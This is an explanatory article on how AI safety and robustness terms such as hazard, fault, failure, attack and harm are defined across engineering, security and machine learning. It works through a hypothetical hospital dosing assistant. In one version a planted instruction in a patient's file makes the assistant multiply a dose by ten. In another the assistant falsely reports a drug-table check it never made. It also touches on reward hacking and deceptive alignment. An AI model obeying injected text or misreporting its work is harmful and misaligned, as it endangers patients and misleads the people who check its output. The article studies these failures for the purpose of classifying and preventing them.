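# How terms in AI safety and robustness are defined and classified: hazard, failure, attack and harm

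## The basic terms and why they conflict

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Robustness, one of its central topics, is a system's ability to keep working properly in unusual or hostile conditions. Both subjects are young and took most of their vocabulary from older ones. *Hazard* and *risk* come from safety engineering, which is applied to systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. *Fault*, *error* and *failure* come from the engineering of dependable computers, and *threat*, *vulnerability* and *attack* come from computer security. Machine-learning researchers and scholars of social harm then added their own terms and sometimes gave the old ones new meanings.

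AI safety borrowed its basic terms from other fields, which define them differently. When hospital software recommends a wrong dose, one specialist may record a failure, another a hazard and a third an incident, and all three may be correct by their own field's definitions. These differences cause problems when the specialists pool their records or try to write a regulation together.

### Ten basic terms

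| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage or loss to people, property, the environment or other things of value | A wrist broken in a fall on the stairs |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A loose stair carpet |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | The same loose carpet is a bigger risk on a busy staircase than in a locked attic |
| Fault | The judged or supposed cause of an error in a system | A badly connected temperature sensor in an oven |
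| Error | The part of a system's state that may lead to a failure | A reading in the oven's controller that is 30 degrees too low |
| Failure | An event in which what a system delivers departs from what it is meant to do | The oven burns the bread |
| Vulnerability | An internal fault that lets something outside the system cause harm to it | A back-door lock that a bank card can open |
| Threat | In security, a possible event that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability | A burglar might get in and read the family's papers |
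| Attack | A deliberate attempt by an adversary to make a system violate one of its intended properties | A burglar works at the lock with a card |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system contributed to harm; some definitions also include events that nearly caused it | A driver-assistance system brakes for a shadow and the car behind runs into it |

The definitions of harm, hazard and risk used here stay close to those in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment. The phrase "other things of value" extends that definition to other damage that many AI researchers care about, such as lost privacy or unfair treatment.

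The guide also places two steps between a hazard and a harm. The loose carpet is the hazard. Anyone on the stairs is in a *hazardous situation*, meaning exposed to the hazard, and a slip is a *hazardous event*, one that can cause harm. The probability of harm depends on the exposure, the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage, for instance by grabbing a banister. Fitting a banister therefore lowers the risk without removing the hazard, whereas nailing down the carpet removes the hazard itself. In French, *risque* can mean either "hazard" or "risk", and IEC (2013), the electrotechnical standards body, warns of this in a note in its vocabulary.

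The definitions of fault, error, failure and vulnerability used here follow Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault causes an error, and the error may lead to a failure. But a fault can stay dormant for years before it causes an error, and many errors never affect anything the user sees. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, which may not match its written specification. A system that follows a bad specification exactly can therefore still fail, and they concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

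Defining the security terms requires three more words. *Confidentiality* means that secrets stay secret, *integrity* means that nobody alters data or systems without permission, and *availability* means that users can use the system when they need it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack* as malicious activity against an information system or the information in it. Because the activity must be malicious, a nurse who deletes a file by mistake has not carried out an attack.

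*Incident* has a wider meaning in security than in most writing about AI. In its cybersecurity guidance, ASPR, the preparedness agency of the US health department, uses a definition that covers "actual or potential jeopardy" to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under this definition, a hospital can have an incident that harms nobody.

### Taxonomies and axes

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting things into them, and an axis is one question used to sort them. A library that shelves its books by subject uses one axis. If it also sorts them by whether readers may borrow them, it uses two.

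Categories are *exclusive* if nothing belongs in two of them at once, and *exhaustive* if everything belongs in at least one. Household bins marked "paper", "glass" and "recyclable" are not exclusive, since a newspaper fits two of them. They are not exhaustive either, because a chicken bone fits none. Adding a bin marked "other" would make them exhaustive but provide no new information about the rubbish, so exhaustiveness alone does little to make a classification useful.

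Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight "viewpoints", each with two options, such as whether the fault arose during development or use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether a person introduced it to cause harm. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, of which they found only 31 likely. Many combinations make no sense. For example, questions about intent do not apply to a fault caused by a cosmic ray. The 31 classes fall into three larger groups (development faults, physical faults and interaction faults), which partly overlap even though the two options within each viewpoint are mutually exclusive.

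Two sound taxonomies can also fail to match because they sort events by different properties. If one sorts by cause and another by victim, more careful wording won't make their categories correspond. There are now enough schemes for classifying AI risk that researchers at MIT maintain a repository to collect and compare them.

### One overdose, four causes

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to read patients' notes and recommend doses, and it recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The four versions below give different causes for this error to show how the terms differ.

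- Version A: The developers rewarded the assistant in training for fast answers and left drug interactions out of the reward. This patient takes a second medicine that slows the body's removal of the first, so the right dose is a tenth of the usual one. The assistant recommends the usual one.
- Version B: A new clinic joins the hospital's network, and its notes use units that never appeared in training. The clinic writes the strength of a solution as "1%", which means 10 milligrams per millilitre. The assistant takes it for 1 milligram per millilitre and recommends ten times the right volume.
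- Version C: Someone has planted an instruction in a document in the patient's file, telling the assistant to multiply the dose by ten. The assistant does so.
- Version D: The assistant misplaces a decimal point and then reports that it has checked the dose against the hospital's drug tables. It has checked nothing. In training, answers that mentioned a check scored well whether or not the check had taken place.

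The number on the screen is equally wrong in every version, but version D also gives a false reassurance, which may lead a busy pharmacist to skip a second look. None of the four causes determines whether the patient is harmed, since the pharmacist may catch the mistake or a nurse may give the drug.

All four versions are failures by the definition that Avižienis and colleagues use. Even A is a failure, because the assistant did what its training rewarded but the hospital had wanted a correct dose. C is the only version in which somebody meant to cause the failure. In A, and arguably D, the training did not reward what the hospital wanted, while in B and C it did. Whether a patient was hurt does not distinguish the versions, since that could have happened or not in any of them.

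### Confusion in print

People who publish taxonomies also mix up these terms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) collected examples from their work at AIAAIC, a group that documents AI incidents and controversies. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though an inadequate fail-safe harms nobody until something else goes wrong. A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on society-scale risks lists security breaches as harms, alongside monetary loss and damage to reputation. A Google DeepMind paper on the risks of large language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, cites AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

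The last example is the clearest. Pownall founded AIAAIC and so has a stake in the complaint, but he and Kanayama give the page and reference number, so anyone can compare the two titles. The security-breach example is weaker. Pownall and Kanayama object that a breach is not harmful in itself but may lead to harm. Many security specialists would answer that the loss has already happened when a stranger reads a confidential file. The disagreement seems to come more from two disciplines having different ideas of what counts as a loss than from a mistake by Critch and Russell.

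Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts "that will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred, so the two differ in timing. The ISO/IEC guide instead defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a risk may never come about. Pownall and Kanayama also describe a hazard as usually meaning "a form of future threat", whereas a hazard in the standards bodies' sense, such as a loose carpet on the stairs, already exists. Official definitions of *hazard* also differ from one another.

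Pownall and Kanayama attribute the conflicts between terms to the lack of standard definitions and the separate needs of different industries and regulators, which is easy to believe. They also suggest that companies prefer "risk" because it draws attention away from damage their products have already done. That may be true of some companies, but Pownall and Kanayama offer no evidence about companies' motives.

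Standards bodies also define these terms inconsistently. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* lists 22 definitions from US government documents. Most differ by a few words, such as whether "the Nation" is among the things that could be harmed, but a few describe different concepts. One defines a threat as the potential cause of an unwanted incident, which is close to what a safety engineer means by a hazard. Another defines it as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is half of the usual definition of risk. The glossary also lists competing definitions of risk from NIST's documents, including one that defines it as a measure of how far a possible event threatens an organisation.

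The terms for what goes wrong inside a system also conflict. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" vary between standards, and follows a 2017 software-engineering vocabulary. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the error's manifestation in the software. Applied to the oven example, the fitter's slip is the error and the bad connection is the fault. Avižienis and colleagues would also call the bad connection the fault, but for them the error is the wrong temperature reading that follows from it. Two engineers who agreed about what happened to the oven could therefore still disagree about whether the error came before or after the fault.

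Khlaaf also finds AI researchers using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, though she allows that a threat can count as a kind of hazard when an analyst studies how security problems affect safety. She is more worried about the word "safety". She argues that some AI researchers call a system safe when it does what people intend, which is not what safety engineers mean by the word. In her example, a self-driving car must take the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. A car can meet the first requirement and violate the second. If a company reports only on the first and calls the result "safety", it assures its customers of something nobody has tested.

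Experts in AI security have now put the vocabulary itself on their list of things to fix. For Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated how important a long list of possible projects was, and seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

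A project to clarify language through a standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. Its average importance score was 15.2 on a scale from −10 to 100, against 46.9 for the leading project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Dividing each project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, about 30 for the taxonomy and about 260 for the deterrence strategy. The taxonomy ranked ninth because it looked cheap, because few others were working on it, or both. The panels were too small for the exact rank to mean much, but it seems sensible to judge that muddled terms are a moderate problem that the field could reduce at modest expense.

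Gekker and colleagues give examples of broader terms than the ten above. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security. "Alignment" can mean alignment with one user's wishes or with the values of a whole society. They also warn against standardising too early. Agreeing on a definition would end some disputes over words, but others reflect real differences in assumptions or goals, and they recommend recording those differences instead of choosing a definition that hides them.

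Product safety offers a precedent for the first kind. OPSS, the British government's office for product safety, drew up a lexicon of risk terms by the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions in rounds until its views converge. OPSS then asked its own staff for comments. The lexicon defines "hazard" as "a potential source of harm", the same definition as in the ISO/IEC guide.

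### Shared terms for a changing field

Agreeing on terms is harder in AI because the field keeps changing. TAILOR, a network of research centres funded by the European Union, responded with an encyclopedia of terms, the *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, planned from the start in two versions. Francesca Pratesi, who worked on it, acknowledged "a certain lack of a common ground in both terms and definitions" in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, and said the aim was a common language built on existing taxonomies where possible.

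In the handbook's chapter on safety, *Safety and Robustness*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues begin by observing that AI inherits some problems from ordinary software, such as bugs, makes others worse, and introduces new ones. One new problem is *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The new problems are clearest where nobody has written out what the system should do and it has to learn this from examples or rewards. Older definitions of failure rely on a specification, and in these cases there may be no written one.

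They also argue that the speed of the field has blurred the line between safety, which they associate with threats that involve no malicious intent, and security, which deals with intentional ones. They point to two popular research areas that both involve an adversary. In an *adversarial attack*, someone alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the system misreads it. For example, a few changed pixels can make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In *data poisoning*, someone tampers with the data from which a system will learn. But the weakness that an attacker exploits with altered pixels may also cause errors when snow covers half the sign, and careless data collection can corrupt a training set about as badly as sabotage can. Repairing such a weakness is therefore both safety work and security work.

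Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, but also by the direction of the threat. In the second test, safety means protecting the environment from the system, and security means protecting the system from the environment. Khlaaf separates the terms in much the same way. The two tests classify version C of the dosing case differently. The planted instruction is a security problem by intent, but it is both a safety and a security problem by direction, because an outsider has interfered with the assistant and the assistant then endangers a patient. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reports that technical and policy writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and recommends intent as the dividing line, though other researchers dispute that recommendation.

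To bring some order to the field, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues divide it into seven groups:

- foundations, such as uncertainty, value alignment and levels of autonomy;
- specification and modelling, which covers how to describe what a system needs to do and how it might fail;
- verification and validation, the gathering of evidence before release that the system meets its requirements and behaves as expected;
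- runtime monitoring and enforcement, which means watching the system in use and steering it back to a safe state;
- human-machine interaction, including the problem of operators who trust the machine too much;
- process assurance and certification;
- ethics, security and privacy, so far as they bear on safety.

These groups classify research activities, not bad events, and a single term may belong to several of them. In version B, the clinic with the unfamiliar units, better testing might have exposed the problem before release, a monitor might have noticed strange inputs on the day, and a less trusting nurse might have queried the volume, so one event involves three groups. A hospital could not use this scheme to count which kinds of dosing error were becoming more common, and the scheme was not designed for that.

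The TAILOR chapter adapts its seven groups from *Towards an AI Safety Landscape* (2019), by Huáscar Espinoza, Han Yu and colleagues. All seven of the paper's authors also edited the proceedings of an AI safety workshop held in Macao in August 2019, according to dblp's listing *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. The scheme draws on three acknowledged sources: a research map by the Future of Life Institute, a body of knowledge on autonomous systems from a University of York programme, and DeepMind's division of technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance.

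The scheme was provisional from the start. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants at a second workshop in February 2020 objected that policy and governance were missing. They proposed splitting the foundations group and asked whether ethics should be its own category and, more basically, whether to build on existing taxonomies or start again. By October 2021 the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) was developing a knowledge base by consensus, with terminology as one of its subject areas.

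Sorting the field by activity remains common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment and then the development of trustworthy systems, which it divides into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification. A funder or a new researcher can use such a list to see what work exists. The hospital needs categories that describe what happened, and the traditions that supply them start from different questions.

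## The engineering view: faults, failures and hazards

Engineers who build aircraft, power stations and large computer systems usually classify trouble by how a system comes to do damage, because damage tends to follow a sequence of events and somebody can intervene at each step. Avižienis and colleagues list four kinds of intervention: preventing faults, removing them, tolerating them so that the service continues, and forecasting how many remain and what they may do. If a hospital recorded only that an overdose had injured a patient, nobody could tell from the record which of the four the hospital had neglected.

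Engineers disagree about where safety analysis should begin. Some start from failures and trace them back to their causes. Others start from hazards, arguing that serious accidents can happen even when nothing has failed.

### From fault to failure

Version B of the dosing case, in which a new clinic writes a drug's strength as "1%", shows the chain from fault to failure. The assistant never learned to read percentages, and this gap is a fault that exists from the day the hospital installs the software. The fault stays dormant as long as every note uses familiar units. The clinic's first note activates it, and Avižienis and colleagues call an input that does this an *activation pattern*. The assistant now has a wrong concentration in its working state, which is the error. When it displays a volume calculated from that concentration, the error becomes part of the service the user receives,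 and the assistant has failed.

Many errors never cause a failure. A second program might repeat the calculation and detect a mismatch, or a doctor might cancel the prescription before the assistant uses the concentration.

The chain also repeats from one system to the next. If an infusion pump takes its setting from the assistant, the assistant's failure is an external fault for the pump, even though nothing is wrong with the pump itself. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software. A server that returns an error has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent that called it. The paper also uses Avižienis and colleagues' distinction between *timing failures*, where a result comes late or never, and *content failures*, where it arrives but is wrong. Investigators have to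 decide which system they are examining before they can identify the fault, so two people looking into the same overdose may give different answers because one is examining the pump and the other the assistant.

An external fault usually needs a weakness inside the system, called a vulnerability, to have any effect. In version C, the planted instruction works only because the assistant treats text in a patient's file as an order. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to radiation that gets into a computer through missing shielding. Their definition of vulnerability covers both cases, which suits a hospital that wants to repair the weakness regardless of who or what exploited it.

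They define *robustness* as dependability with respect to external faults. This definition fits version B badly, because the clinic's note is correct and it is hard to call anything outside the assistant a fault. Machine-learning researchers would still treat B as a standard robustness problem, since the inputs have changed since training.

### Where faults come from

The eight viewpoints by which Avižienis and colleagues sort faults look like this when applied to versions B and C:

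| Viewpoint | Options | B: the gap in training | C: the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development or use | Development | Use |
| Location | Inside or outside the system | Inside | Outside |
| Origin | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or nonmalicious | Nonmalicious | Malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or nondeliberate | Nondeliberate, if nobody thought of percentages | Does not apply |
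| Capability | Accidental or due to incompetence | Open to dispute | Does not apply |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent until retraining | Permanent until someone removes the document |

The entries for intent and capability reflect how Avižienis and colleagues classify human-made faults. They divide these faults first by objective. If a fault is malicious, they do not classify it further by the person's intent or skill. They divide nonmalicious faults into mistakes, where people do not realise what they are doing, and bad decisions, where people do what they meant to do but it turns out to be wrong. A "deliberate" fault in this scheme may therefore be innocent. For example, developers might leave out a check to keep a program fast or cheap, and discover only when the system fails that the decision was a fault. Rewarding the assistant for speed in version A was probably a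 fault of this kind.

Either kind of nonmalicious fault may be an accident or a result of incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues added this division because people tend to call anything without malice an accident, which hides the cases where someone lacked the skill for the job. Organisations can be incompetent too, as in their example of AAS, a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system whose development collapsed at a cost of $1.5 billion. They admit that deciding who was incompetent may take a board of inquiry or a court. A hospital could therefore establish within a day that a fault was in the software, but spend years arguing about whether it resulted from incompetence.

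By their numbering, only six of the 31 likely fault classes are malicious, and five are natural. The other 20 come from people who meant no harm; ten are mistakes and ten are bad decisions. These counts don't show how often each kind of fault occurs.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) instead builds its categories from faults found in real agent systems. It sorts fault types, symptoms and root causes separately, then uses a statistical method to find which ones tend to occur together. In a survey of 145 developers, the average rating for the relevance of the fault types was 3.97 out of 5, and 74.9% of ratings were 4 or higher. These ratings are good evidence that developers recognise the problems from their own work, but they don't show that two developers would put the same bug in the same category. The study also uses "fault" slightly differently from Avižienis and colleagues.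 In the study a fault has a root cause, whereas for them a fault is the judged cause of what follows. Investigators can always look for an earlier cause, so they have to choose where to stop.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the contract for the assistant required it to reply within two seconds and recommend the standard dose of each drug. In version A, the assistant does both, but the standard dose is ten times what this patient can tolerate. The supplier could still say that the product worked correctly, because it met the terms of the contract.

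Avižienis and colleagues would side with the hospital, since they judge failure by what a system is for. They would call the missing clause about drug interactions a *specification fault*, specifically an omission. They would also count a misreading, an unwarranted assumption or a typing error in the specification as a specification fault. But people often notice such a fault only through its consequences, and the hospital would then have to persuade a sceptical supplier that the system was always meant to allow for other medicines.

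Measuring failure against the written specification would avoid this argument. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work through long tasks, defines a failure as a violation of the service specification. This is understandable, since researchers who examine many runs need a test they can apply the same way each time. The definition also lets the study separate recovered errors, such as a badly formed request that the agent later corrects, from safety failures, such as an unauthorised disclosure of information, which count as failures however good the final answer is. But under this definition, version A might not appear in the hospital's failure records. For a hospital, a definition that leads to some disputes seems better than one that counts the poisoning of a patient as a success.

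Avižienis and colleagues also describe failures by how they appear to the user. All four versions are content failures, and all are *unsignalled*, meaning that no warning accompanies them. In their scheme, a detection mechanism can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by staying silent. Version D doesn't quite fit either case, because the assistant reports a check that never took place. The scheme would class D as an unsignalled failure, the same as A, and would leave out the false report, which matters most to the pharmacist.

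### Starting from the hazard

Under the ISO/IEC definition, a hazard can exist without a fault. For example, a lawnmower's blade is a hazard even when the mower is working properly. Engineers can therefore list hazards before anything goes wrong and then ask how each might hurt someone.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. A safe product can still have hazards. Many people take "safe" as a promise that it has none, so ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". To reduce risk, they say designers should first try to remove the hazard, then add guards, and rely on instructions last, because guards can fail and people may not read instructions. For the hospital, this would mean first retraining the assistant, then setting a maximum dose on the pumps, and finally putting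 a warning on the screen.

The car industry began with a narrower standard, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunctions include random hardware failures, such as a chip that wears out, and systematic failures, such as a bug present in every copy of a program. The standard rests on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything worked as the designers intended.

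That assumption no longer held for driver assistance systems. A camera system may miss a pedestrian in low sun even when every part works and the software has no bugs. ISO (2022) addressed such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Its central term is *functional insufficiency*, which covers both an inadequate specification and a limit on what the system can do. ISO notes that the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour when it meets a *triggering condition*, which has much the same role as an activation pattern has for a fault.

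ISO's example is a car that steers itself on motorways while a camera monitors the driver's attention. The steering system has an insufficiency that sends the car off course in certain conditions, and the camera has one that makes it miss a distracted driver in certain other conditions. Harm can occur only if both sets of conditions hold while the driver is distracted.

ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. Avižienis and colleagues would surely do so, since an inadequate specification is close to what they call a specification fault. The claim that harm can occur without a malfunction therefore depends partly on how narrowly one defines malfunction. The separate standard still changes what engineers do. They look for departures from the intended design under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 also requires them to ask whether the design was good enough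 and to search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet.

If hospitals used the car industry's standards, version A would be an insufficiency of specification. B and D would probably be limits on performance, though B could also be an insufficiency of specification if the specification never mentioned percentages. C would fall outside ISO 21448 because ISO covers attacks in a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

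### Accidents in which nothing fails

The best-known argument for starting from hazards comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she rejects the assumption that accidents will not occur if components do not fail. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed during its descent. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

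Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*. More reliable legs on the lander would not have prevented it. She thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow too complex for anyone to plan or test every interaction.

She makes the same point about whole systems. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while it releases toxic material into the neighbourhood. Safety can also exist without reliability. Operators who ignore their instructions are unreliable by definition, but some have prevented accidents by doing so. The two goals can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it bursts, the higher pressure may do more damage.

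This dispute is partly about words. Leveson says that a component has failed only if it does not meet its specified requirements, so by her definition no component failed in this crash. Avižienis and colleagues judge by function, so they would say that the lander failed, because its function was to land. They would probably also count the software as a failed component, because its function was to turn the engines off on the ground, and would blame a specification that left out the leg signals.

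The chemical plant is harder to redescribe this way, because it performs its function, which is to make chemicals. Leveson treats protecting the neighbours as a *constraint* on how the plant may achieve its purpose. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish safety from reliability. They define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and they note that some attributes of a dependable system conflict with others.

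The remaining disagreement is about where engineers should spend their time, and here Leveson's case is strong. A team that looks for failing parts will tend to add spare parts, which bring their own problems. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe the near meltdown of the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core. They also observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way in which a ship might sink. Similarly, a pump that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum would stop many overdoses in all four versions of the dosing case, including ones with causes that nobody has imagined.

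Khlaaf applies this reasoning to AI. She objects to researchers who borrow failure modes and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list each part of a machine, the ways it can fail and what would follow. The method suits hardware because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and a bug produces the same fault in every copy until somebody changes the design. Machine learning is harder still to analyse this way, since the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers cannot calculate the danger of the whole system by adding up the failure rates of its parts.

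Khlaaf would start from a hazard and then estimate its severity and likelihood. In one of her examples, a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms some groups, which can happen without any part of the model failing. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

She adds that nobody can make such estimates without first stating where the system will operate. Engineers of self-driving cars call this statement an *operational design domain*. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. General-purpose models usually have no such stated limits, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their overall risk impossible to assess. Her advice would have helped in version B. If the hospital had written down which units the assistant could read, it would have had a reason to check the new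 clinic's notes.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes applying Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, to the most capable AI models. The analyst examines how the model interacts with the people and equipment around it, as well as what happens inside it. The method's long record in aviation is some reason to expect it to transfer, though an aircraft has far fewer uses than a general-purpose model.

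### The case for studying failures

Not all reliability engineers accept Leveson's argument. In a column for Accendo Reliability, one with more than 35 years in the field replied to her directly. He grants that a reliable operation can be unsafe and an unreliable one safe, but holds that a reliable operation is still "inherently a safer operation" than an unreliable one. His evidence is his own experience, which is weak support. The claim is still plausible, and it is compatible with Leveson's examples because a correlation can have exceptions, just as smoking is correlated with lung cancer even though some smokers never get it.

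The stronger argument for studying failures is that they leave a record. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts reported AI failures by four questions, to make it easier to choose a response to the next one: what the consequences were and for whom, how far people intended the failure, how hard it would have been to prevent, and at what stage of the product's life it arose. One case similar to the hospital's is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the consequences as physical and affecting individuals, and the level of intent as negligence. They judge that the failure was preventable with some difficulty and that it arose in design, development and operation.

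Following Leveson's earlier work, they define a failure as a system not performing its expected function, but they do not always keep to this definition. Their list of failures includes software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on Chinese social media. They acknowledge that the software does what its operators intend, but call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the effects harmful. Leveson wanted a separate word for this sort of case. If "failure" also covers harmful systems that work as intended, readers can no longer tell from the word whether engineers should repair the system or whether somebody should stop using it.

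Scott and Yampolskiy also admit that their judgements of preventability and intention are partly subjective. In version B, they would record negligence if the developers could reasonably have foreseen a clinic that writes percentages, and an accident if not.

Safety work needs records of past failures because they reveal hazards that an analyst would have missed, and it needs hazard analysis to cover accidents that have not happened yet. Leveson is right that a count of component failures is a poor measure of safety, but a hospital still needs to count wrong doses because those counts are its best source of warnings.

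### Adapting the chain to machine learning

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, combines the two approaches. He keeps the chain from Avižienis and colleagues but replaces the fault with ISO's insufficiency. A cause, such as missing training data, leaves an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition in the input exposes it, and the model gives an erroneous output. Other software may then catch the output, for instance by checking whether it is plausible. Burton calls the result a *safety-related failure* only when these checks do not compensate enough and the error could lead to an unsafe action.

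He then defines what would count as acceptably safe. A complete list of correct outputs is impossible for most machine learning, so he uses a kind of contract. Let $A(i)$ mean that an input $i$ satisfies the stated assumptions, and $G(i)$ that the system's output for that input meets its safety guarantees. If $P(i)$ is the probability of meeting the input in use, the system is acceptable when

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \geq AC$$

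where $AC$, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability of a safe output. The left-hand side is the share of inputs satisfying the assumptions for which the guarantees hold. If the hospital will tolerate one overdose in 10,000 recommendations, $AC$ is 0.9999.

This formula depends heavily on the assumptions. If they specify that all notes use milligrams per millilitre, the clinic's notes fall outside the contract, and the assistant could get every one of them wrong without affecting the score. Burton says developers must also argue that the assumptions hold and will continue to hold, but he does not address that argument.

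He also points out that nobody knows $P(i)$ for a complicated environment. In practice, testers count failures in a sample of inputs, and the result depends on which inputs they choose. If the hospital ran 30,000 representative tests and saw no overdose, it could say with about 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 10,000. If the sample contained no percentages, the hospital could not use those tests to estimate how often overdoses would occur in the clinic.

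Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, change the meaning of "hazard", defining an *AI hazard* as a root cause of a system's inability to do what it should. They list 24, including incorrect data labels, lack of robustness and insufficient documentation, and sort them by three axes: the stage of development or use, the level at which someone has to act, and whether the problem is technical, procedural or "socio-technical", meaning that it also requires social and cultural judgement. Most of these are what Avižienis and colleagues would call faults, or the causes of faults. Insufficient documentation, for example, is only a remote potential source of harm, because several other things must go wrong before anyone is hurt.

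The list is a good reminder for developers, because each entry indicates when to act and what kind of remedy to try, but it is less useful for classifying what happened. Version B could be insufficient data representation, operational data issues or data drift, depending on whether one emphasises the training, the tests or the later change. Version C has no obvious place in the list. The list includes data poisoning, but that means tampering with training data, and the planted instruction arrived during use.

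Schnitzer and colleagues simulated applying their method to software that detects dangerous electrical faults in power grids. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for a total of four hours and worked through four of the 24 hazards. They could dismiss one, discriminatory bias in the data, at once because the data consisted only of voltages and currents. The exercise shows that a team can follow the procedure, but finding out whether it makes a system safer would take a comparison with projects that did not use it.

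The most recent attempt, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), returns to the ISO/IEC definitions. It examines *safety cases*, in which a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written them, and several AI developers now include them in their safety policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain that the AI versions leave out much of the method. In their view, these documents mostly argue that a finished model has shown no dangerous behaviour in tests, which they compare with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in a test. Aircraft engineers also point to decisions they made throughout the design.

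Feakins and colleagues propose that AI developers identify hazards, reduce the risk from each, and record the risk that remains. They outline how this would work for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more protection.

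They suggest that a *hazardous event* in the ISO/IEC guide corresponds to what AI safety researchers call a "threat model", a description of how a system might cause a catastrophe. The match is loose, because their two examples of hazardous events are lasting properties of a model rather than events, and would fit better under "hazard". The examples are a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

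Much of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise considers only catastrophes, which one influential paper sets at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues regard a badly specified goal as a hazard, and ask whether it becomes one only when it could do damage on that scale. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, it is a hazard even if the possible harm is smaller, because the size of the harm affects only the risk. A developer may reasonably study the largest risks first, but the smaller hazards still exist if a safety case omits them.

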